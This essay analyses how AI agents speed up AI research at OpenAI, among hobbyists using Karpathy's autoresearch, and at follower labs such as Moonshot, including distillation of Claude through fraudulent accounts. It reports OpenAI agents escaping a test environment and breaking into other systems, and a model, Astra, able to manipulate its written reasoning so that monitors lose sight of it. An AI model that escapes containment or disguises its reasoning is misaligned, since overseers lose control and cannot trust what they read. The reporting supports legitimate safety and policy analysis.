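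The newest commitments are also voluntary. Several labs signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is unclear whether auditors will see a model when staff start using it or only when the company is ready to sell it.

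The US government has already restricted a lab's internal use of its models without any of these rules. Its June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the company received it. But the directive was an export control based on nationality, and by Anthropic's account, American staff could keep using both models.

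## OpenAI in 2026: research agents and the effect of safety restrictions

OpenAI has published more detailed figures than Anthropic on how its researchers use AI, as the technology writer Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It released accounts on 6 September and 18 November 2026. The September account also shows what happened to OpenAI's research computing when the company restricted its best model for safety reasons, which is rare evidence on whether such restrictions slow research.

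### How much the agents do

Until June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff worked, and in October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises the second account. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. This increase fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The highest use by individual researchers reached $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

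These figures measure activity. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 counts the agents' running time, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took it to mean days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' text into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August the agents were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, but this probably understates their role in planning somewhat, because a decision takes a sentence and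 the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines.

By November it was less clear that people were ahead of the agents in ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in early September, they credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in ideas.

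### What a 46% success rate is worth

OpenAI estimates that in October, agents needed no human intervention to finish 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

To calculate the success rates it published in September, OpenAI took a random 2% of the conversations between staff and agents from January to July and used an AI classifier to find evidence of how each task had turned out. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out can raise or lower the reported rate. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%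 to 60%. The September rates also counted tasks in which a person had helped, so they are not comparable with November's 46%.

Part of the rise in the success rate since March may come from how researchers chose tasks rather than from better models. The mix of tasks they delegated changed as they learned what agents were good at. If they stopped delegating hopeless tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

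The success rate also says little about time saved unless one knows what a failure costs. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. On average:

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March average) | 2.8 hours | 6% |
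| 46% (October average) | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 25% (rate for serving code) | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 79% (rate for monitoring runs) | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Under these invented assumptions, doubling the success rate saves nearly five times as much time, because at 23% the half-hour of overhead cancels most of the benefit. The real savings could be larger, since a failed attempt often leaves something usable and the researcher can do other work in the meantime. They could also be smaller if a wrong answer looks right and takes hours to catch.

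Agents usually failed at serving code, even though it is easy to test for correctness and speed. AI may therefore not speed up every task with a checkable answer, and capabilities research may have more stubborn bottlenecks than one would expect from how easily its results can be measured. Agents did best at watching training runs, which is useful for both capabilities and safety research because it helps labs notice bugs and misbehaviour.

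Naam thinks OpenAI's data undermine the forecasts of imminent superhuman researchers. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks put the frontier in September at 26.7 hours. Critics replied that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible, and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. Both replies have some merit. Nobody would expect a human colleague to finish every task either, and OpenAI reports no human success rate for comparison. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain that way, and it supports METR's caution in limiting its finding about Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

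### Signs of a bottleneck

OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is the most they would have given up, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, a gain equal to hiring two-thirds more staff. Adding staff helps less than speeding everyone up by the same factor, so this answer implies a serial labor acceleration below 1.7. This limit is close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic in the spring and far below the tenfold figure Cotra inferred for Anthropic in the autumn.

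Experiments also seem to have increased much less than the use of agents. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's November charts as showing that use of agents had grown about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argued that this should lower confidence in METR's estimate for Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and its staff should be getting a similar speedup.

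Amdahl's law implies some levelling off once agents have sped up the coding and researchers are waiting for something else. OpenAI names compute as one such limit. But the number of experiments is a crude measure of progress. It might stay flat while researchers make real progress by running larger or better-chosen experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

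Neither account gives separate figures for safety researchers and everyone else, the figures that matter most to the dispute over safety and capabilities. When the first account came out, an employee who had just joined OpenAI said they hoped other companies and safety organisations would publish similar data "so we can see whether capabilities or safety is being accelerated more".

### Two restrictions, two results

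In July, OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into other computer systems. On 20 July it shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training its models, and then restored it with much stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Some other research resumed sooner. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Most of the Astra-class computing that still ran between 20 July and 6 August was used to test the new safety and security measures.

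The second restriction was narrower. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its risk framework, and required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class experiments fell another 59.2%. Computing for other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

Those three percentages are enough to work out roughly how the computing was divided. If Astra's share before the restriction was x, then

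0.85 × 0.592x = 0.172 × (1 − x),

so x is about 25%. Out of every 100 chips working on reinforcement learning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra lost well over half of its computing, but total computing fell by only about 2%. Researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the computing they could no longer devote to Astra. The company concluded that computing will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses", and that any discussion of pacing AI should cover what happens to that computing.

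Restricting one dangerous model may therefore do little to reduce total AI research at a lab that has other models to work on. July's restriction reduced research much more because every team depended on the same training service. If a government wanted to slow research as a whole, limiting total experiment compute would probably work better than limiting a particular model, as Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also implies.

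It does not follow that the August restriction failed to slow progress. An hour of computing on an older model may teach researchers less about building the next one. The table below shows how much the slowdown depends on that, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute and treating these workloads as if they were all of OpenAI's experiments:

| Value of an hour on other models, relative to Astra | Loss of useful computing | Loss of research speed |
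|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 1% |
| Half | 14% | 6% |
| A quarter | 27% | 13% |
| Nothing | 59% | 33% |

OpenAI's data doesn't show which row is right. A smaller model may do nearly as well for researchers who mostly want to know whether a new training method works, but it may be useless for studying behaviour that appears only in the strongest model. Some of the most important safety research involves studying such behaviour, so a restriction like this could slow safety work on Astra more than it slowed capabilities research overall.

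The comparison also covers only one week, just after OpenAI's teams had come out of a two-week pause, so some of the increase for other models might have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. The figures cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the first stage of training, which is usually the largest. They also do not show whether the freed computing went to safety research or to ordinary capabilities work.

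The restrictions don't seem to have reduced the help that researchers got from agents. The median researcher's daily use stayed at around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers gained a much stronger assistant while the company was restricting experiments on it. Willison's blog also includes a suggestion for limiting the use of models as research assistants. The lab with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Substitution would weaken that rule too, since the lab could use its second-best model and lose only the difference between the two.

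### Is OpenAI reckless?

OpenAI's safeguards in July were too weak for the danger, since its agents got past them. The company's response once it knew is harder to judge.

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable training, lost time against close rivals as a result, and published data that showed the delay. It also says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But the pause was short. At the rate in Gan's scenario, a lab that put all its compute into safety for two weeks would get only about a sixth of the way to halving the danger. OpenAI also began to release Astra about four weeks after confining it to more secure environments, so the restriction delayed the model only briefly, though that may have been long enough to make the release safe.

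OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the whole industry to slow down. In the essay "An Alien Mind", published on the same day as the September account, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the rules that labs now set for themselves. In November he proposed a measure for coordinating a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

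One reason for the warning was that researchers are losing one of their main ways to check what their models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of bad intentions. But Astra can manipulate this written reasoning, and models can complete some complex tasks without producing any. Pachocki described the ability to rely on such monitoring as "progressively diminishing". Safety researchers are losing this tool while they gain better assistants, and the ratio of their speed to that of capabilities researchers does not measure the loss.

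OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it admits that it doesn't know how to get safely all the way to aligned recursive self-improvement and can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. It justifies the goal by arguing that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Similarly, Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them for defence. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to powerful AI.

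The argument is not necessarily circular. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about using AI labour for safety, and defenders did benefit from early access to Mythos Preview. But the argument only works if the defensive uses come before the dangerous ones, and an AI researcher that speeds up both fields equally doesn't ensure that. Developers can also choose which abilities to build first. In its summary of Pachocki's essay, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the point that labs can steer progress and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement.

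OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop if continuing would pose an "unacceptable" risk. The July pause gives that promise some credibility. But the company decides for itself what is unacceptable, and it paused in July after the agents had already caused trouble. If a system could hide its behaviour better, a lab that waits for an incident might act too late.

The dismissal of three safety researchers also raised doubts about whether staff could report problems freely. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published an open letter on 8 October, a week after news of their dismissal. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that OpenAI's communications about the case had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak said he was told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate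 the July incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not say more specifically what they had done (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

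Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the material the researchers shared. A lab has good reasons to protect some information. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make staff more guarded with outside evaluators, because employees who don't know exactly what was forbidden may withhold information they are allowed to share. That would be a loss, since METR can only check what a lab's staff are willing to show it.

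Few companies have warned as plainly about their own product as OpenAI has, so the evidence does not support calling it indifferent to the danger. A better argument for calling it reckless is that it set a date for building an automated researcher before it knew how to do so safely, and has not said what evidence would make it delay.

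## Autoresearch: AI-run experiments by hobbyists and small labs

People outside the large labs also have research agents. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, released a small free program called autoresearch. It lets an AI agent run experiments on a language model overnight on a single rented chip. If hobbyists can advance AI this way, restricting a few large labs will preserve less time for safety work.

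### A night of five-minute experiments

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes three files that matter. One prepares the training text and scores the results, and the agent may not touch it. Another contains the model and all its training code. The third is a page of plain-English instructions for the agent, and it is the only one the person edits. The agent, which can be Claude, Codex or something similar, repeats four steps:

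1. It changes the training code.
2. It trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data.
4. It keeps the change if the score improved, undoes it if not, and starts again.

Because every experiment runs for the same five minutes, the agent can fairly compare very different changes, such as a larger model and a higher learning rate. On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

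Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's own agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. According to Willison, Karpathy suggests renting eight H100s for about $24 an hour. At that rate, 700 five-minute runs on one chip would cost only about $175, plus the agent's fees.

The gains carried over to a larger, though still small, model. The agent had worked on 12-layer models, and *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that the same changes improved 24-layer models. Together, the changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some fixed Karpathy's oversights, such as a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention spread too thinly across the text. Others only adjusted settings.

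A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that he had told the agent to look for ideas in a public contest for training small models quickly. The agent came back with more tuning and some changes to the model's design. At least two of the design changes helped, and people had invented those two.

Critics in the same discussion called autoresearch a reinvention of hyperparameter tuning, the automated search for good settings that researchers have used for years. One argued that ordinary search software would have found most of the improvements faster. Karpathy replied that the agent learns from earlier experiments and can write any code. The second round supports him, since a search over settings would not have produced new parts for the model. The critics' objection is reasonable for much of the first round.

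Short experiments can also mislead, because a change may help in the first five minutes and hold the model back later. When an agent tries hundreds of changes, some will look better by luck. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzes eight agent runs on a similar task. Of the results that agents took for improvements, only 16% really beat the run's best so far, but later experiments built on 91%. Karpathy's test on a larger model guards against this problem, and a hobbyist who skips such a test may end up with many gains that aren't real.

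More chips make the loop faster but less efficient. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented chips, gave the agent 16 chips. The agent took about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken about 72 hours on one chip, according to SkyPilot's simulation. It was nine times faster but used about 128 chip-hours instead of 72. A lab with thousands of chips can easily spare the extra chip-hours, whereas a hobbyist may prefer to wait.

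The method spread quickly. By June, *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) had used autoresearch agents to set its best record for training models that make predictions from tables of data. Hobbyists don't need a data-centre chip, because Karpathy points owners of MacBooks and other small computers to adapted versions of the program.

### The contest to train a small GPT

The contest that Karpathy's agent consulted is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants use eight H100s to train a GPT model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can. In April, METR (2026) analysed the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

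METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by a factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest by a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these roughly equal the total speedup. So far the contestants have gained much more from published research than they have added to it, although inventions became more common as the contest went on.

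Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but most of the recent human entries were no deeper. One agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

In 2025, agents fell short of the contest's human records even when they were told how the improvements worked. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next, in 19 tasks. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining the improvement, the best agent recovered about 46%. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, its gains disappeared by the third step.

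Newer models do far better. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry claimed 2,600. They had no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, so it closed

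(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 52%, and GPT-5.5, released only in April, 8%. Anthropic's filter against frontier AI development evidently did not get in the way, because Fable 5 did much better than its fallback, Opus 4.8.

This differs slightly from the test that Zhao and colleagues set. It measures one large gap instead of 19 small ones, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model. Two runs by the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so small differences between models mean little, but noise can't explain the difference between 8% and 82%.

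The stronger models won mainly by being better experimenters. They retested borderline results, measured how much luck affected the score, and removed old changes that no longer helped. None of them invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports the same weakness in an earlier experiment. Over two weeks in May, two agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, but depended on ideas that people kept posting online. When the rules required original ideas, neither agent improved on its starting point.

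So a hobbyist can now pay for an AI agent that runs experiments competently, at a roughly known price. In July, METR (2026) estimated that making training another 1% faster in the contest costs about $2,500 in human labour, based largely on interviews with two prolific entrants. It also compared people with agents at different budgets, including the cost of chips. The best agents it tested were better value than people for budgets up to about $3,000, which was enough to make training a little over 1% faster. Above that, people were better value.

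This suggests that agents working alone help small spenders the most, at least for a while. A lab that spends millions on a problem soon exhausts what the agents can find. But METR did not test people and agents working together, and the best agents it tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect's results suggest that Fable 5 would remain good value for longer.

### How R1's reasoning training spread

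DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the training. In the central method, a model attempts a maths problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out examples of good reasoning.

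Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues had reproduced the effect for less than $30 in a project called TinyZero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try a combination, check it and try another. It learned this only for a narrow kind of puzzle, so TinyZero reproduced R1's technique but not its abilities.

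Soon afterwards, the Stanford-led s1 project took a shortcut by fine-tuning (further training) a larger Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $20 at Karpathy's suggested price. The resulting model did well on competition maths, but it had learned by imitating a stronger model.

Published work made both projects possible. The teams used Alibaba's model weights and free training software, and each relied on a bigger lab for either the method or the worked solutions. AI assistance probably added little, since the tools of early 2025 slowed the programmers in METR's trial. The tools may have helped more with small new projects like these, but both teams were specialists who could have written the code themselves.

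By October 2026, AI could take over the specialists' part. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight chips each and a raw Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which could continue text but had not learned to follow instructions. The agents chose the training data, wrote the training programs and decided what to try next. After 104 hours they had matched the version that Alibaba's own staff had trained for users:

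| | Raw model | Agents' version | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agents could use | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Tests hidden from the agents | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The campaign cost about $12,000, including fees for the agents. People built the system, set the goal and kept the machines running, but gave no research advice.

AI replaced the labour and much of the expertise, but the agents still depended on published work, and other people had supplied the model, the data and the techniques. The agents could not consult a stronger model, but stronger models had written much of the public training data. Within an hour all four agents had settled on the same collection of worked solutions, and they made their gains by combining known methods. They rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct.

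### Who can use the help

How soon small groups can copy a frontier technique depends partly on how hard it is to turn a paper into working code. CORE-Bench tests the easy case, where an agent is given a paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis. Anthropic notes that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark 15 months later.

PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write the code from the paper alone. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, the best agent scored 21% across 20 papers. Doctoral researchers scored 41% on a few of those papers after 48 hours. Those agents are long out of date, so the scores are poor evidence of what a hobbyist can do now. Athanor is better evidence, although its agents had starter code for several standard methods.

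Reproducing a result also requires someone who knows what to ask for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session, rated how well the user understood the task, and judged whether the session succeeded. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

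| | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up with no code written, after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the benefit of expertise therefore comes from moving beyond the novice stage, and formal training in programming matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

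The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude treated having to correct the user as one sign of a novice, but corrections are also more likely in a session that is going badly. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but that would not remove this problem. The study also can't show who gained the most from AI, since it has no sessions without AI and a novice who now succeeds 15% of the time may previously have had no chance.

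Intermediate users matter most for the worry about careless developers. Someone who has read a few papers and trained a small model can direct an agent almost as successfully as an expert. People can learn enough to build a system without learning much about its dangers, so this group could grow faster than the number of people who understand the risks.

### What a hobbyist can buy

More people can now do this research, but few can pay for a frontier training run. Training a model as good as GPT-2 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, according to the documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's free code for building a small chatbot. That cost about $73 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and newer models have probably used more.

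At nanochat's price per operation, budgets compare with Grok 4 as follows:

| Budget | Operations | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| $73 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 12.5 million |
| $1,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 910,000 |
| $12,000 (cost of the Athanor campaign) | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 76,000 |
| $1 million | 5.5 × 10²³ | 910 |

A hobbyist would have to spend about $900 million to match Grok 4's training compute. Better ideas from an agent can't make up for a gap of this size. If autoresearch made a $1,000 budget go 11% further, the factor in the second row would fall from 910,000 to about 820,000.

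Small groups also can't afford to test whether their improvements work in a frontier model. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters may have little in common with training one with more than 100 billion. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to train the first dangerously capable model from scratch, but small actors could still shorten the time left for safety work in other ways.

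### Ideas that labs take up

A lab can run the large test that a hobbyist can't afford. The clearest example is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024. Labs later used it to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Moonshot, the lab behind Kimi, found that Muon needed about half as much training compute as the usual optimizer.

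Most of the benefit of an idea that reduces training compute goes to whoever trains the largest models. Halving the compute saves a hobbyist about $36 on a GPT-2-grade model. On a run the size of Grok 4's, at the same price per unit of compute, it saves about $450 million, or lets the lab train a better model for the same money. Small groups that publish their findings therefore help leading labs and those labs' rivals much more than they help one another.

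But people invented Muon, and AI agents have not yet contributed anything comparable to the contest. Until they do, autoresearch will mostly give labs small improvements that their own agents could have found. Karpathy expects "all LLM frontier labs" to run such loops themselves, with swarms of agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. The OpenAI figures suggest that something similar is already happening. If so, his program may have mattered more for showing everyone how simple the method was than for its 20 improvements.

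### Altering a model someone else has trained

Fine-tuning avoids most of the compute gap because another company has already paid for the expensive part. Alibaba has reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the model with 4 billion parameters took

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations.

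That would cost about $1.6 million at nanochat's price, roughly 130 times the cost of the Athanor campaign. The agents made the raw model much more useful for a small fraction of its original cost.

This kind of AI help gives a careless individual the most new power. The same training methods can remove a model's refusals or make it better at one harmful task, and the person no longer needs to know how to use them. But fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, so the danger depends largely on how capable the published weights are. Athanor's agents caught up with Alibaba's small model but did not produce a rival to the much stronger system doing the research. Rented training services extend this route to people who don't want to manage chips.

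### Falling costs

The compute gap also shrinks over time. OpenAI's original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Over the next seven years, cheaper computing and better methods cut that cost to $73, a factor of nearly 600, or about 2.5 a year. If costs for large models fell as fast, someone with $1,000 could match the results of Grok 4's training run in about 15 years, and a group with $1 million could do so in seven or eight.

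Autoresearch itself has moved those dates very little. Its two rounds cut the time to match GPT-2 by 18%, a reduction that would take less than three months at the average rate costs have fallen since 2019. Earlier work on the code had achieved more, since the same task took 3.04 hours at the end of January. Agents would bring the dates forward by years only if they kept finding improvements that work at large scale.

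A much faster fall in the cost of building AI would also let leading labs go further with their own budgets, so they would probably still reach any dangerous level of ability first. The risk from small actors comes later, when many people can afford to build what only a few companies could before. By then, people will need defences that work even if some builders are careless, and faster research leaves less time to prepare them.

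Many independent safety researchers also have small budgets, so an agent that is good value below $3,000 suits them. They can study many questions on small models. But autoresearch needs a score that a computer can calculate after every experiment, and many safety questions still lack one.

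## Moonshot and other follower labs: who gets the help and how careful they are

Several companies a few months behind the leading AI labs have the staff and computing power for something close to a frontier training run, which hobbyists can't afford. One of them, the Beijing startup Moonshot, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. A month later it was still the strongest open-weight model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). If the leading labs' AI helped build it, those labs are also speeding up developers whose safety decisions they don't control.

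### Three months behind, or six

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights came out. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on 1 September. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

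A model's lag grows by a day every day, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Fable 5.1 by 3 December. Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic is harder to measure. Moonshot was already selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but Anthropic's staff may have had Fable 5.1 well before the public did.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. In May, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If the ratio of private to public lag still holds, K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would be about five and a half months on private tests.

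How far Kimi K3 trails the leading models depends on the kind of test. It scored close to them on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder reports that it was far behind in mathematics and in independent hacking tests. In government tests described by TechInformed, models tried to run code of their choice by exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 failed on all 41, while the best models it was compared with succeeded on 20, on average. I'd estimate the lag at three months on public tests and perhaps six on work that nobody can train for.

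### Borrowed coding assistants

Follower labs can gain from a leading lab's AI by using it to assist their engineers, training their own models on its answers, and reading about the methods behind it.

Chinese labs have no legitimate way to get help from Claude, because Anthropic does not sell it commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Resellers get around the ban with networks of fraudulent accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closes an account, a new one replaces it. An engineer who debugs training code through a reseller would be hard to spot, since the session looks like any other customer's.

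Moonshot's engineers also need Claude less and less. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are Moonshot's own figures, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders couldn't check them until the weights were public.

A rough calculation gives the cost of relying on one's own, slightly older tools. Suppose better tools double a lab's pace over a year, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic, and suppose the gain builds up smoothly. A follower with tools three months behind then works at

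2^(−3/12) ≈ 0.84

of the leader's pace. With tools six months behind, it works at 0.71. A ban on Claude would therefore cost Moonshot something like a sixth to a third of its speed if it obeyed the ban completely. A lab with no capable model of its own would lose half, but open weights mean that hardly any lab is in that position now.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, the second route, is often legitimate, and labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

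*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) widened the accusation to seven labs. The September counts below come from two summaries of that report, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) and 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

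| Accusation made in | Lab | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba (April to June) | nearly 29 million |
| September | Moonshot (May to July) | over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek (14 days in July) | over 12.1 million |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million |

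Alibaba's two figures may overlap. If the counts are right, DeepSeek's average daily traffic in those two weeks of July was more than five times the total Anthropic reported in February.

Only Anthropic can see most of the evidence. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with Moonshot and supports limits on chip exports to China.

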